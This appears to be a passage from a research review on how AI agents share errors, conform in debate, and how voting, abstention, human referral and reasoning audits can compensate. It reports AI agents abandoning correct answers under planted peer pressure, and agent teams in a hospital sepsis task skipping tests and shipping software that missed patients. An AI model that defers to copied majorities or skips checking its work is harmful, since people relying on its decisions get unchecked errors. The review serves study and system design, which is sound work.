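Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Adjusted agreement rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Kohli's panel also suggests that agreement rises with accuracy. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families reduced the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93, more than the loss of two judges would explain.

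*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that how often models make the same mistake depends on whether they can abstain. When Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose a candidate, they made the same wrong decision in more than 75% of the cases where they erred together, compared with 50% expected by chance. When models could abstain, they made the same wrong decision less often than the 33% expected by chance. Abstaining may give models another way to be wrong, since some will abstain where others choose a candidate.

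Wrong answer keys could also make better models seem to share more mistakes. The table is based on the assumptions that models err independently on four-option questions, that their errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, and that the key is wrong for 2% of questions.

| True accuracy of each model | Same wrong answer when both are marked wrong | Agreement adjusted for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
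| 70% | 38% | 0.03 |
| 95% | 87% | 0.26 |

If the answer key had no errors, the figures would be 33% and 0 in both rows. The more accurate models make so few real mistakes that when both are marked wrong on a question, the answer key is usually wrong. Adjusting for accuracy does not remove this effect.

Goel and colleagues found only slightly more overlap on harder questions. This is some evidence against wrong answer keys causing the overlap, because questions with wrong keys would look hard. Repeating the comparison on questions whose answers experts had checked would be more convincing. The finding that better models overlap more comes from comparing models of different accuracy, mostly from 2025 or earlier, rather than from following the same developers' models over time.

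Even if the trend is real, better models may share fewer mistakes in total. For example, if two weak models are both wrong on 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 45% of those, they share a wrong answer on 9% of all questions. If two stronger models are both wrong on 5% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 70% of those, they share a wrong answer on 3.5% of all questions. The stronger models are safer, but a vote is less likely to correct their remaining mistakes.

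## How discussion spreads mistakes

Models share many errors even when they answer separately, and discussion can add more. Agents that first answered independently may copy one another's mistakes, and a later vote then counts each copy as a separate judgment.

Suppose an agent sees that most of the others favour one answer. It treats each of their answers as separate evidence, although some may have been copied from other agents. It then switches to the majority's answer, so the next agent sees a larger majority and has what looks like an even stronger reason to switch.

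### How an information cascade starts

Economists call this an information cascade. *Steering the Herd* (2025) builds on the classic model, which Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published in 1992. In that model, agents decide one after another, and each has some private evidence and sees the earlier decisions, but not the evidence behind them.

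Suppose a version is equally likely to be safe or faulty, and the company's agents take turns announcing which they think it is. Each agent has run its own test, which is right 70% of the time.

- The first agent announces what its test shows.
- The second agent does the same. If its test contradicts the first announcement, the evidence is evenly balanced, and the model assumes that the agent then follows its own test.
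- If the first two announcements agree, the third agent should repeat them whatever its own test shows, because two tests outweigh one.
- The third announcement therefore reveals nothing about the third test, so the fourth agent faces the same choice as the third, and so does every later agent.

If the first two announcements disagree, they cancel out and the process starts again with the third agent.

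The first two tests are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so a cascade is wrong with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or 15.5%. With 11 agents, the final majority is right 84.3% of the time, compared with 92.2% if they had all announced their results at once. With 101 agents, it is right only 84.5% of the time, while a simultaneous vote would almost always be right.

The agents in this example correctly treat ten identical announcements in a row as no more evidence than two tests, which gives odds of about 5.4 to 1. A better test, right 90% of the time, can still overturn those odds. An agent that mistook the ten announcements for ten independent tests would put the odds at about 4,800 to 1 and would need very strong new evidence to reverse its conclusion.

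### Early choices in large groups of agents

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) looked for cascades in large populations of agents, using 13 models one at a time. Each agent in turn saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some runs, agents could also see how many recommendations each song already had. Runs without these counts measured each song's own appeal.

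When agents could see the counts, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted those of the remaining 690 better than the songs' own appeal did. This held for 12 of the 13 models when the titles were in random order, and for all 13 when the most popular songs came first. Different songs also became hits in parallel runs of the same model.

Hashemi and colleagues compared the agents with people who downloaded unfamiliar songs in the 2006 Music Lab experiment. Among people, popularity moved back towards the songs' own appeal in 15 of 16 groups. Among language models, it moved in either direction, and the average change was close to zero when popular songs were listed first. The comparison is rough because people listened to the music, while the agents only read lyrics. Models designed to reason before answering followed the download counts less than other models did, and GPT-5 followed them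 about as much as people did when popular songs were listed first.

### Why similar agents settle on the majority view

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, gave an early theoretical account of how this happens in a debate. They assume that an agent's answer depends on its interpretation of the task, an idea that Hu and colleagues later used to argue in favour of debate. After reading n responses, the agent gives each interpretation θ a weight proportional to

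P(θ) × P(x | θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ),

where x is the task and z₁ to zₙ are the responses. Multiplying the terms for the responses treats each response as separate evidence, even if some agents copied others.

Suppose the task favours the right interpretation by 3 to 1, and each response from a mistaken agent favours a wrong one by 3 to 2. After two responses, the right interpretation is still ahead. After three, the wrong one leads, and after ten it leads by about 19 to 1.

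Estornell and Liu prove that if all the agents are copies of one model, the chance that a round of debate changes the most likely interpretation approaches zero as the group grows. When many responses are similar, they outweigh both the other responses and the task. The more agents share a misconception, the less accurate the average agent is at the end of the debate.

The first two theorems also imply that a group that starts with the right interpretation will tend to keep it. They describe what happens as the number of agents or similar responses grows without limit, but most debates involve only a few agents. Estornell and Liu improved results on four benchmarks by keeping the most varied responses, keeping those most relevant to the task, or refuting misconceptions.

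Later theories differed on whether debate helps on average, but experiments confirmed that it can do harm. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that debate could lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Agents often switched from right answers to wrong ones after reading the others' reasoning. In several 2026 studies, researchers wrote the other agents' answers themselves to measure the effect of each kind of message.

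### How often agents abandon correct answers

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models. Each model answered a question alone, then again after reading what other models had supposedly said. The questions came from MMLU, GPQA (difficult science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions without answer options). The table shows the percentage of correct answers that models changed to the group's wrong answer.

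| What the other models answered | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gave a wrong answer | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Most gave the same wrong answer, one the right answer | 15.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
| All four gave the same wrong answer | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| All four did so and claimed to be certain | 18.6 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| All four did so and gave a short reason | 24.9 | 54.9 | 74.2 |

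Some of the abandoned answers were probably lucky guesses, so Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at answers that a model had kept when one other model contradicted it. A unanimous wrong group still overturned 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. For comparison, people in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment went along with a unanimous wrong group on about 32% of trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026).

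Groups also corrected mistakes. When all the other models in a group gave the right answer, models adopted it on 59.6% of the questions they had got wrong on MMLU, 70.0% on GPQA and 94.3% on SimpleQA. On all three benchmarks, the group was more likely to correct a model that was wrong than to mislead one that was right.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, reached the opposite conclusion using four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and six simulated peers. The models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers when the peers all agreed on a wrong one, and corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers when the peers all agreed on the right one. With divided peers, these rates were 15.6% and 32.7%, so unanimity raised the rate of abandoning correct answers by 47 percentage points but the rate of correcting wrong ones by only 19.

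That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the divided peers already favoured the right answer. Three of them gave it, and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The averages also hide large differences between models. Qwen2.5-7B followed a unanimous group almost every time, abandoning 95.5% of its right answers and correcting 98.2% of its wrong ones. Gemma 2 9B abandoned 18.4% and corrected 5.0%.

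Giving way to a group is often reasonable. Suppose five independent agents are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and four of them contradict the fifth. The odds are about 13 to 1 that the four are right. An agent makes a mistake when it gives four copied answers the same weight as four independent ones. Experiments that make the whole group wrong on purpose measure how agents respond to such a group, but not how often groups are wrong in real discussions.

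### Group size, expertise and length

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, studied an agent that reads what five others write and then decides alone. All six agents used the same model. The researchers told some of the five to argue for the same wrong option, while the rest tried to answer correctly. The table shows the deciding agent's accuracy, in percent, on science, mathematics and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro.

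| Model | 0 wrong agents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 51.0 | 47.8 | 41.2 | 29.3 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 58.7 | 57.7 | 54.3 | 36.2 | 23.3 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42.5 | 42.8 | 40.8 | 26.5 | 13.3 | 8.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 38.2 | 37.8 | 34.2 | 20.3 | 10.3 | 0.5 |

One or two wrong agents did little harm, but accuracy fell quickly once they formed a majority. A reasoning model, o4-mini, showed a similar pattern on questions about social stereotypes. But the deciding agent had instructions to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" and not to explain its choice. Accuracy may therefore have fallen partly because the agent followed these instructions, especially when all five responses were wrong.

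More capable opponents usually lowered the decider's score more. With three wrong agents, a Qwen2.5 7B decider scored 29.9% on MMLU-Pro when those agents used the same model and 22.6% when they used Qwen2.5 14B. Ko and colleagues suggest that agents are also more easily persuaded by models from their own family. The evidence for this is mixed, since Gemma 3 12B lowered the score to 22.2%, slightly more than Qwen2.5 14B did. GPT-4o, the strongest of these models, lowered it only to 25.2%.

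A single wrong agent became more persuasive when it wrote more. Lengthening its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score on the stereotype questions by 3 to 4 points. Qwen2.5 14B's score fell by about 10 points on the questions whose text contained the answer, but hardly fell on those where the right answer was "unknown". Longer arguments also contain more claims, so length may not be the only cause.

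Giving a peer a title had a smaller effect than agreement among peers. When peers were divided in the experiment by Qu and colleagues, calling one of them something like "team leader" raised the share of correct answers that agents abandoned from 15.6% to 20.6%. In Hussain and Nielbo's test, a group was less persuasive when it claimed to be certain.

### Three explanations with different remedies

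When a whole group ends a discussion with the same wrong answer, there are at least three possible explanations:

- The agents deferred to numbers. Hiding how many agents support each answer should help.
- A fluent but wrong argument persuaded them. Hiding the count won't help much, but checking the argument will, for example by running the code it describes.
- They all leaned towards the wrong answer from the start. They would have reached it without any discussion, so the group needs new evidence or models with different weaknesses.

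A researcher can tell these apart by saving every agent's private answer and then assigning the agents to different conditions. Some see only a count of answers, some see only an argument, some see both, and some see nothing and are asked to reconsider. Changes in the last condition can't come from other agents. *LLMs Trust Their Own* uses a related design, in which seven agents give the same wrong answer with or without labels that identify them. This separates the effect of the agents' identity from the effect of their number.

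Hussain and Nielbo chose the wrong answers to the multiple-choice questions arbitrarily, which largely rules out a shared leaning as an explanation. In their test, adding a short reason to a bare answer made little difference, so most of the effect came from the answers themselves. Arguments can matter more in longer discussions. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes seven agents discussing whether spiders move towards people. Four began with the right answer, but the group repeated a plausible story about spiders seeking the nearest cover and had agreed on the wrong answer by the third round. Deference to the majority can't explain how that change began, because the majority was right at first.

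In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared a live debate among ten copies of a model with control conditions. In one control, each agent revised its answer alone. In another, each agent read solutions to unrelated problems. The table gives the final accuracy of the group's vote on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with unusually large numbers.

| Model | Debate | Revised alone | Read unrelated solutions |
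|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |

During the debate, Ministral's agents abandoned 70% of their correct answers. Much of the damage seems to have come from the extra text rather than from deference. Showing the agents unrelated solutions lowered the group's accuracy by 17 points compared with revising alone, which is more than half of the loss in the debate. None of the three explanations covers this effect. The debating agents also agreed with one another less than those that revised alone.

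Researchers read 100 failed debates for *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) and sorted them by cause. They judged that agents had reinforced one another's wrong assumptions in 65 of them. In another 17, the right answer came up but wasn't chosen in the end. Transcripts can't show whether the agents would have made the same mistakes alone, so some of the 65 failures may have had little to do with discussion.

### When discussion corrects mistakes

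Discussion is fairly safe when most agents start out right. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that began in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time. *SLMJury* (2026) had three copies of Qwen3-4B judge answers by debating. They kept the right verdict when all three began with it, but when they began divided, the others led a correct agent to change its verdict in 35% to 40% of cases. Overall, the debate was still only slightly less accurate than one agent, at 87.0% compared with 87.8%.

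Peers that are trying to be right can also help. In tests by Ko and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 46.8% of science, mathematics and engineering questions correctly on its own, and 53.8% after reading responses from five such agents.

Whether discussion makes agents more accurate overall depends on how often they are right to begin with. On difficult MMLU questions, the Qwen agents in Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers and abandoned 12.9% of their right ones. At these rates, corrections outnumber new mistakes only while agents are right less than 59% of the time (18.9/(18.9 + 12.9)). The group's final accuracy was 60.7%, so it had little left to gain. On GSM-Hard, the break-even accuracy was 73%, well above the agents' accuracy, so discussion probably helped, though revising their answers without discussion helped slightly more.

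Telling agents to stand firm protects their wrong answers as well as their right ones. Hussain and Nielbo tried five instructions meant to reduce conformity. The strongest stopped a wrong group from changing an extra 7.9% of correct MMLU answers, but it also lowered by 15.3 points the share of mistakes that a right group could correct. Asking models to reason first worked better on subjects where they could work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics. The share of correct answers kept rose by 7.2 points, and the share of mistakes corrected rose by 9.6. Reasoning first made no clear difference on subjects that depend on recall.

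### Moral choices before and after discussion

Discussion can change agents' choices even when a question has no agreed answer. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compared six models, alone and in groups of two or three, on dilemmas about whether to harm one person directly to benefit several others. All six models judged this more acceptable in groups. Human groups shift in the same direction because people pay more attention to outcomes, whereas the models either gave less weight to moral rules or became more impartial.

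Todorov, Müller and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, gave five different models 1,000 dilemmas about a self-driving car that must hit one of two groups. The models voted privately and, if they disagreed, discussed the case for up to five rounds. They ended up unanimous in 94.7% of cases. An agent that began in the minority had about 27 times the odds of changing its vote as one that began in the majority, after allowing for the model, the topic and the length of its messages.

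The researchers measured how strongly features such as age or species influenced each choice, then compared the results with the preferences of millions of people. The average gap grew from 0.209 for the private votes to 0.315 for the group decisions. The groups favoured people over animals much more strongly than human respondents did. The gap on gender, however, fell from 0.112 to 0.005.

Discussion may not explain all of this. If five models each independently favour saving people over animals 80% of the time, their majority favours it 94% of the time without any discussion. Comparing the group decisions with majority votes on the private answers would separate the effect of discussion from the effect of majority voting. The human respondents answered alone, so the study can't show whether groups of people would have shifted in the same way.

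### Checking less when others are present

Agents in a team can also let mistakes through because no one checks the whole result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either a single agent or a team of agents, with a manager and eight programmers, to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. No program could meet both the safety and cost targets in the instructions. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's.

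Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average safety gap across five Claude models. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was making one agent responsible for the whole program's safety and giving every agent a written safety specification. Teams also checked less on a second task, a news recommender, but this explained less of the difference in safety.

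## Decision rules that allow for shared errors

When most agents make the same mistake, a majority vote makes it the group's decision. Designers can respond by choosing different agents, changing how votes count, leaving some questions to a person, or looking at the agents' reasoning as well as their answers. Most of these methods need something an ordinary vote doesn't, usually a set of questions with known answers.

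### Choosing agents that make different mistakes

If agents made mistakes independently, the best group of a given size would consist of the most accurate agents, as Turkmen and colleagues prove for yes-or-no questions. When mistakes overlap, adding a slightly weaker agent can help the group more than adding another strong one that fails on the same questions as the existing members.

One selection method needs every model's answers to a large set of questions with known answers. It starts with the most accurate model, then repeatedly adds the model whose answers provide the most information about the right answer, given the answers of the models already chosen. For each combination of answers from the chosen models, the group gives whichever answer was more often right when that combination occurred in the original set, rather than taking an ordinary vote.

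In one run on medical questions, the method chose GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose individual accuracies ranged from 83.1% to 72.9%. Choosing by accuracy alone would have put four OpenAI models first. Groups of five chosen by the method were wrong on 16.3% of questions on average, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. A version that only penalised similar answers did less well, adding models with about 66% accuracy early on and levelling off at an error rate of around 17.3%.

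With larger groups, there are too few labelled questions to cover the possible combinations of answers. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can combine in 8,192 ways, and in a test on general knowledge the method had only 8,000 labelled questions to learn from. Its error rate rose from 14.1% with six models to about 17.1% with all 13. The method also gained little on film reviews, where the average hidden correlation between models was 0.90 and no choice of models offered much variety.

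A company may have no labelled questions like the ones it needs to settle. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for signs of shared errors in ordinary text instead. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with a file compressor. Compressors shorten text by exploiting repeated patterns, so two responses with common patterns take up less space when compressed together. If C(x) and C(y) are the compressed lengths of two responses, and C(xy) is the compressed length of both together, the distance between them is

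(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

Two responses that take up 400 bytes each and 600 bytes together are therefore at a distance of 0.5. The researchers then shuffled the bytes of every response and measured the distances again. They removed the part of the original distances that the shuffled distances predicted, which left differences in how models arrange text rather than in length or character frequency.

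Pairs of models that differed more on this measure chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, after the researchers allowed for accuracy and similarity in meaning. The average correlation was only −0.22, and it weakened to −0.11 when they used a different measure of meaning.

Tieman and Markou also picked the 200 most varied of all 501,942 possible groups of five. Under majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 and 71.6 for random groups of similar accuracy. When four of the five models had to agree, the varied groups answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they answered. Because the comparison groups had similar accuracy, the result doesn't show whether a varied group would beat the five most accurate models.

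### Counting families instead of models

A designer can also group models by family and give each family one vote. Suppose five versions of one model call the accounting program safe, and four models from four other families call it faulty. Under this rule, "faulty" wins four to one, although it would lose five to four if each model had its own vote.

In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested this idea on 17 models that answer questions about images. The models came from eight families, and five of them belonged to the Qwen2.5-VL family. The correlation between models' errors averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. On VQAv2, a general set of questions, the 17 models were equivalent to about 2.9 independent voters. In the proposed method, the models in each family vote first, and the families then vote on the results. Both votes use log-odds weights, so the method needs labelled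 questions to measure accuracy.

On 2.5% of the VQAv2 questions, the best model was right but the majority was wrong. An ordinary weighted vote got none of these right, while family voting got 26%, a gain of 0.65 right answers per 100 questions in the whole set. But family voting was 1.5 percentage points less accurate on the 47.7% of questions that both the best model and the majority got right. It lost about 0.7 right answers per 100 questions there, which cancels the gain.

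Bugaud therefore tried giving strong families more weight. This was 0.49 points more accurate than the ordinary weighted vote on VQAv2, but 0.60 points less accurate on a test that involves reading text in images. The best models on that test belong to the Qwen2.5-VL family, while another family has only one model, which scored 46%. A milder rule reduces the weight of models from large families without giving all families equal weight. It improved accuracy on all three benchmarks, but by at most 0.31 points.

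A model's family name is an imperfect guide to which other models share its errors. Li and Hai found no clear family effect among 20 open-weight models after allowing for accuracy and task. Three of the five Qwen2.5-VL models in Bugaud's test were further-trained versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, so they probably had more in common than most models from one developer.

### Weighting votes without an answer key

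To set log-odds weights, the designer has to know how accurate each agent is. *Beyond Majority Voting* describes ways to estimate each agent's accuracy from how often agents agree. A rule called Optimal Weight then uses these estimates to calculate the log-odds weights for questions with several options.

Two independent agents agree on a yes-or-no question when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are x and y, then

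2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2x − 1)(2y − 1).

Suppose the first and second agents agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The product of the first two figures divided by the third is 0.64, which equals (2x − 1)², where x is the first agent's accuracy. So 2x − 1 is 0.8, and the first agent is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for the second agent and 70% for the third. The calculation needs no answer key, but it assumes that the agents err independently and do better than chance.

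The paper's second rule, Inverse Surprising Popularity, adapts a 2017 method for human crowds. The original method chooses the answer that is more popular than the members' own answers would suggest. In the new version, the designer uses past answers to estimate how many votes each option would get if every agent's colleagues had answered differently. The winner is the option whose actual votes exceed this estimate by the most.

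The paper illustrates the rule with four agents, here called M, N, Y and Z. M and N are always right about yes-or-no questions, while Y and Z guess. The company doesn't know this, but its records show that M and N always agree and that every other pair agrees half the time. On a new question, M and N answer "faulty" and Y and Z answer "safe".

To find the expected votes for "faulty", the company first considers M. If N had said "safe", M would never have said "faulty". If Y or Z had given the opposite answer, M would still have said "faulty" half the time. M therefore contributes the average of 0, 1/2 and 1/2, which is 1/3. N also contributes 1/3, while Y and Z contribute 1/2 each.

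| Option | Actual votes | Expected votes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 2 | 1.67 | +0.33 |
| Safe | 2 | 2.33 | −0.33 |

"Faulty" wins, which is correct. This rule is right however Y and Z guess. A majority vote with random tie-breaking is right 87.5% of the time, and the 2017 method 75%.

The rule works here because M and N agree for a good reason. Suppose instead that they are copies, always giving the same answer and right only 60% of the time, while Y and Z are independent and each right 70% of the time. If M and N say "faulty" and Y and Z say "safe", the evidence favours "safe" by about 3.6 to 1. But "faulty" gets 2 votes, more than the expected 1.72, so the rule chooses it. Estimates of accuracy based on agreement fail in the same way, because two copies that always agree look like two excellent agents. The main theorems exclude such cases by assuming independence, although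 an appendix relaxes that assumption.

The researchers tested both rules on groups made up of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. The table shows percentages of correct answers. The best single model appears only for comparison, because identifying it requires an answer key.

| Task | Majority vote | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Optimal Weight, estimated accuracies | Best single model |
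|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing preferred replies (UltraFeedback) | 72.2 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| Predicting who leaves a maternal health programme (ARMMAN) | 85.2 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.3 |

These gains are small but fairly dependable. Optimal Weight, with accuracies estimated from agreement, beat majority voting in 47 of 48 cases (16 combinations of models on each of three tasks). On MMLU questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, majority voting was right 17.2% of the time, Inverse Surprising Popularity 18.7% and Optimal Weight with these estimates still only 24.8%.

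### Setting the number of approvals by the cost of mistakes

A company that decides whether to release software can make two kinds of mistake, and they seldom cost the same. Li and Hai studied rules that approve a proposal if at least k of n agents do. They measure the loss from such a rule as

loss = share of good proposals rejected + κ × share of bad proposals approved.

The number κ is the loss from approving a bad proposal divided by the loss from rejecting a good one, multiplied by the ratio of bad proposals to good ones. If one version in five is faulty, and releasing a faulty version causes 16 times as much loss as holding back a safe one, then κ is 16 × 0.2/0.8, or 4.

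Now suppose five independent agents each approve 80% of safe versions and 25% of faulty ones.

| Approvals required | Safe versions rejected | Faulty versions approved | Loss when κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8% | 10.4% | 0.47 |
| 4 | 26.3% | 1.6% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 67.2% | 0.1% | 0.68 |

The company should require four approvals. If κ were 1, a simple majority of three would be best, with a loss of 0.16.

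Raising the requirement from three approvals to four changes the decision only when exactly three agents approve. This result is 2.3 times as likely for a safe version as for a faulty one. Because 2.3 is less than κ, the company does better to reject the version. Exactly four approvals are 28 times as likely for a safe version, so a version with four is worth accepting. Shared errors change these ratios and therefore the best requirement.

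Li and Hai tested the method with 28 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models voted on 400 factual claims, 400 solutions to mathematical problems, 357 programs, and 400 answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. Half of the mathematical solutions contained a planted arithmetic error, and 157 of the programs contained a planted fault. Each model judged every item four times, giving 174,384 votes.

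The researchers used the odd-numbered items to estimate how often each agent approved good and bad items, and how strongly the agents' errors were correlated on each kind. They then chose voting requirements for groups of three to nine agents, with κ between 0.25 and 4, and measured the losses on the even-numbered items.

| Rule | Average loss × 100 |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Requirement based on costs, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
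| Requirement based on costs and measured correlations | 50.77 |

Accounting for both costs and correlations reduced the loss by 15.7%, and 82% of that reduction came from accounting for costs. Modelling correlations changed the requirement in 41% of cases but lowered the loss by only a further 1.73 points (95% interval 0.68 to 2.33). So a company that knows what its mistakes cost can get most of the benefit without measuring how agents' errors overlap, but it still needs labelled cases to estimate how often each agent approves good and bad items.

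The method barely helped groups made up of repeated samples from one model. The median hidden correlation between such samples was 1.00, so they nearly always made the same mistakes, and the best choice of how many approvals to require reduced their loss by only 2%. The number required makes no difference when all the agents vote alike. The agents in this experiment gave one-word verdicts without reasoning first, which left little room for their answers to vary by chance. When five models reasoned before judging factual claims, the estimated correlation between samples from the same model fell to 0.80, still well above the 0.38 between different models.

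The test items came from the same benchmarks as the items used for estimation, and many of their errors were planted. A company whose new faults differ from its old ones could choose the wrong requirement. It would also need to recalculate if faults became more or less common, because that changes κ.

### Letting weak agents abstain

Some agents' votes may make the group less accurate. Suppose three independent agents are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and four others only 40% of the time. A majority of all seven is right 66% of the time, but a majority of the first three is right 90% of the time.

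*Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) models agents that learn from practice whether to vote. Each agent answers a series of questions and finds out whether each answer was right. Its belief about its own competence follows a Beta(α, β) distribution, where α goes up by one after each right answer and β after each wrong one. On the final question, the agent votes only if it is confident enough that its competence exceeds one half.

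If an agent starts with α = β = 1 and gets three practice questions right and two wrong, its belief about its competence becomes Beta(4, 3). The probability that its competence exceeds one half is about 66%, so the agent votes if the threshold is 50% and abstains if it is 75%.

Karge proves a lower bound on the probability that the remaining voters decide correctly, and extends the jury theorem's guarantee for large groups to this setting. The proof assumes that each agent's competence is fixed, that the final question resembles the practice questions, and that agents answer independently, so these guarantees do not cover shared errors.

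Whether an agent abstains also depends on its overall record, not on the individual question, so an agent that usually does well will vote even on a kind of question it always gets wrong. The rule is cruder than log-odds weighting because it counts every vote equally. Karge checked the results with simulated agents, so it is still unclear how much the method would help language models.

### Withholding the group's decision

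A group can also leave doubtful questions to a person. *From Debate to Decision* proposes a method called conformal social choice, which produces a shortlist of answers. The system acts if the list has exactly one answer and otherwise refers the question to a person.

After a debate, each agent gives a probability for every option, and the system averages them. To decide which options belong on a shortlist, the designer runs the same debate on calibration questions with known answers and records 1 minus the average probability of the right answer for each. Suppose there are 99 calibration questions and the shortlist should include the right answer 95% of the time. The designer sorts the scores from low to high and takes the 95th. If that score is 0.9, the shortlist for a new question includes every option with an average probability of at least 0.1.

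Suppose the agents give "fix" 85%, "withdraw" 8% and "release" 7%. Only "fix" is included in the list, so the system acts. If the figures are 60%, 30% and 10%, all three options are included and a person decides.

The shortlist for a new question is guaranteed to have at least a 95% probability of containing the right answer, provided that the round of debate is fixed in advance. The agents and the debate procedure must also stay the same as during calibration, so the guarantee would no longer hold after an update to one of the models. Finally, the new question must be exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning that every possible order of the questions is equally likely. Random draws from one source meet this condition, but next year's software faults may not.

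Unlike the jury theorem, the guarantee doesn't require independent or well-calibrated agents. If the agents share a mistake, it appears as often among the calibration questions as among new ones, on average, and the shortlists become longer to allow for it.

But the 95% is an average over the random draw of the calibration questions and the new question, so it doesn't apply separately to each question or subject, or to the questions on which the system acts. For example, if 95 of 100 shortlists contain the right answer and 50 have only one option, all five failures could be among those 50. The system would then be right on only 90% of the decisions it made itself. The guarantee also doesn't cover a system that keeps debating until a shortlist has only one answer.

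The researchers tested the method on 4,158 questions from eight subjects, with Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B as the agents. After the last round, the agents agreed on a wrong answer to 586 questions, and the method referred 81.9% of these to a person. It also referred 31.9% of the 3,434 questions that the agents all answered correctly. So about seven in ten of the unanimous answers it referred were correct.

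Results varied greatly by subject. In law, the method referred 97.5% of the wrong unanimous answers but also 95.9% of the right ones, so a person would have had to decide nearly everything. In mathematics, it referred only 11.4% of the wrong unanimous answers. The agents were right on about 94% of the mathematics questions, so shortlists with one answer were almost enough to meet the 95% target.

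A much simpler rule caught mistakes about as well as the conformal method. It referred every question on which no option reached an average probability of 95%. This caught 79.4% of the wrong unanimous answers, but also referred 26.8% of the right ones. The conformal method's advantages are its guarantee and the shortlist it gives the reviewer.

### Examining where the agents' reasoning diverges

A correct minority may have better reasons than the majority, but counting answers ignores those reasons. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, a system that takes them into account. It needs each agent's written reasoning and an additional language model to act as auditor.

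The system splits every agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps with the same meaning, producing a tree in which agents follow the same path until their reasoning diverges. At each fork, the auditor reads the steps that led there and the next few along each branch. It checks the arithmetic, logic and assumptions, then chooses a branch. In one example, it rejected a solution that included someone the problem didn't mention and another that mixed up quantities for pizzas of different sizes.

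An auditor may simply follow the branch that most agents took. To discourage this, the researchers trained the auditor on problems with known answers, where the right branch sometimes had more support and sometimes less.

In tests with small models, AgentAuditor was on average about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks. On the GSM8K word problems, when the majority was wrong but some agent was right, AgentAuditor chose the right answer in 65.4% of cases, compared with 6.7% for a judge that read all the solutions in full. When the majority was right, AgentAuditor kept the majority's answer 97.3% of the time and the judge 89.6%. AgentAuditor also processed about 45% less text than the judge.

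At these rates, auditing helps unless right majorities outnumber wrong majorities with a right minority by more than about 24 to 1. Stronger models make fewer mistakes of that kind, so auditing has less to correct. With agents based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gain on GSM8K shrank to between 0.4 and 0.7 points.

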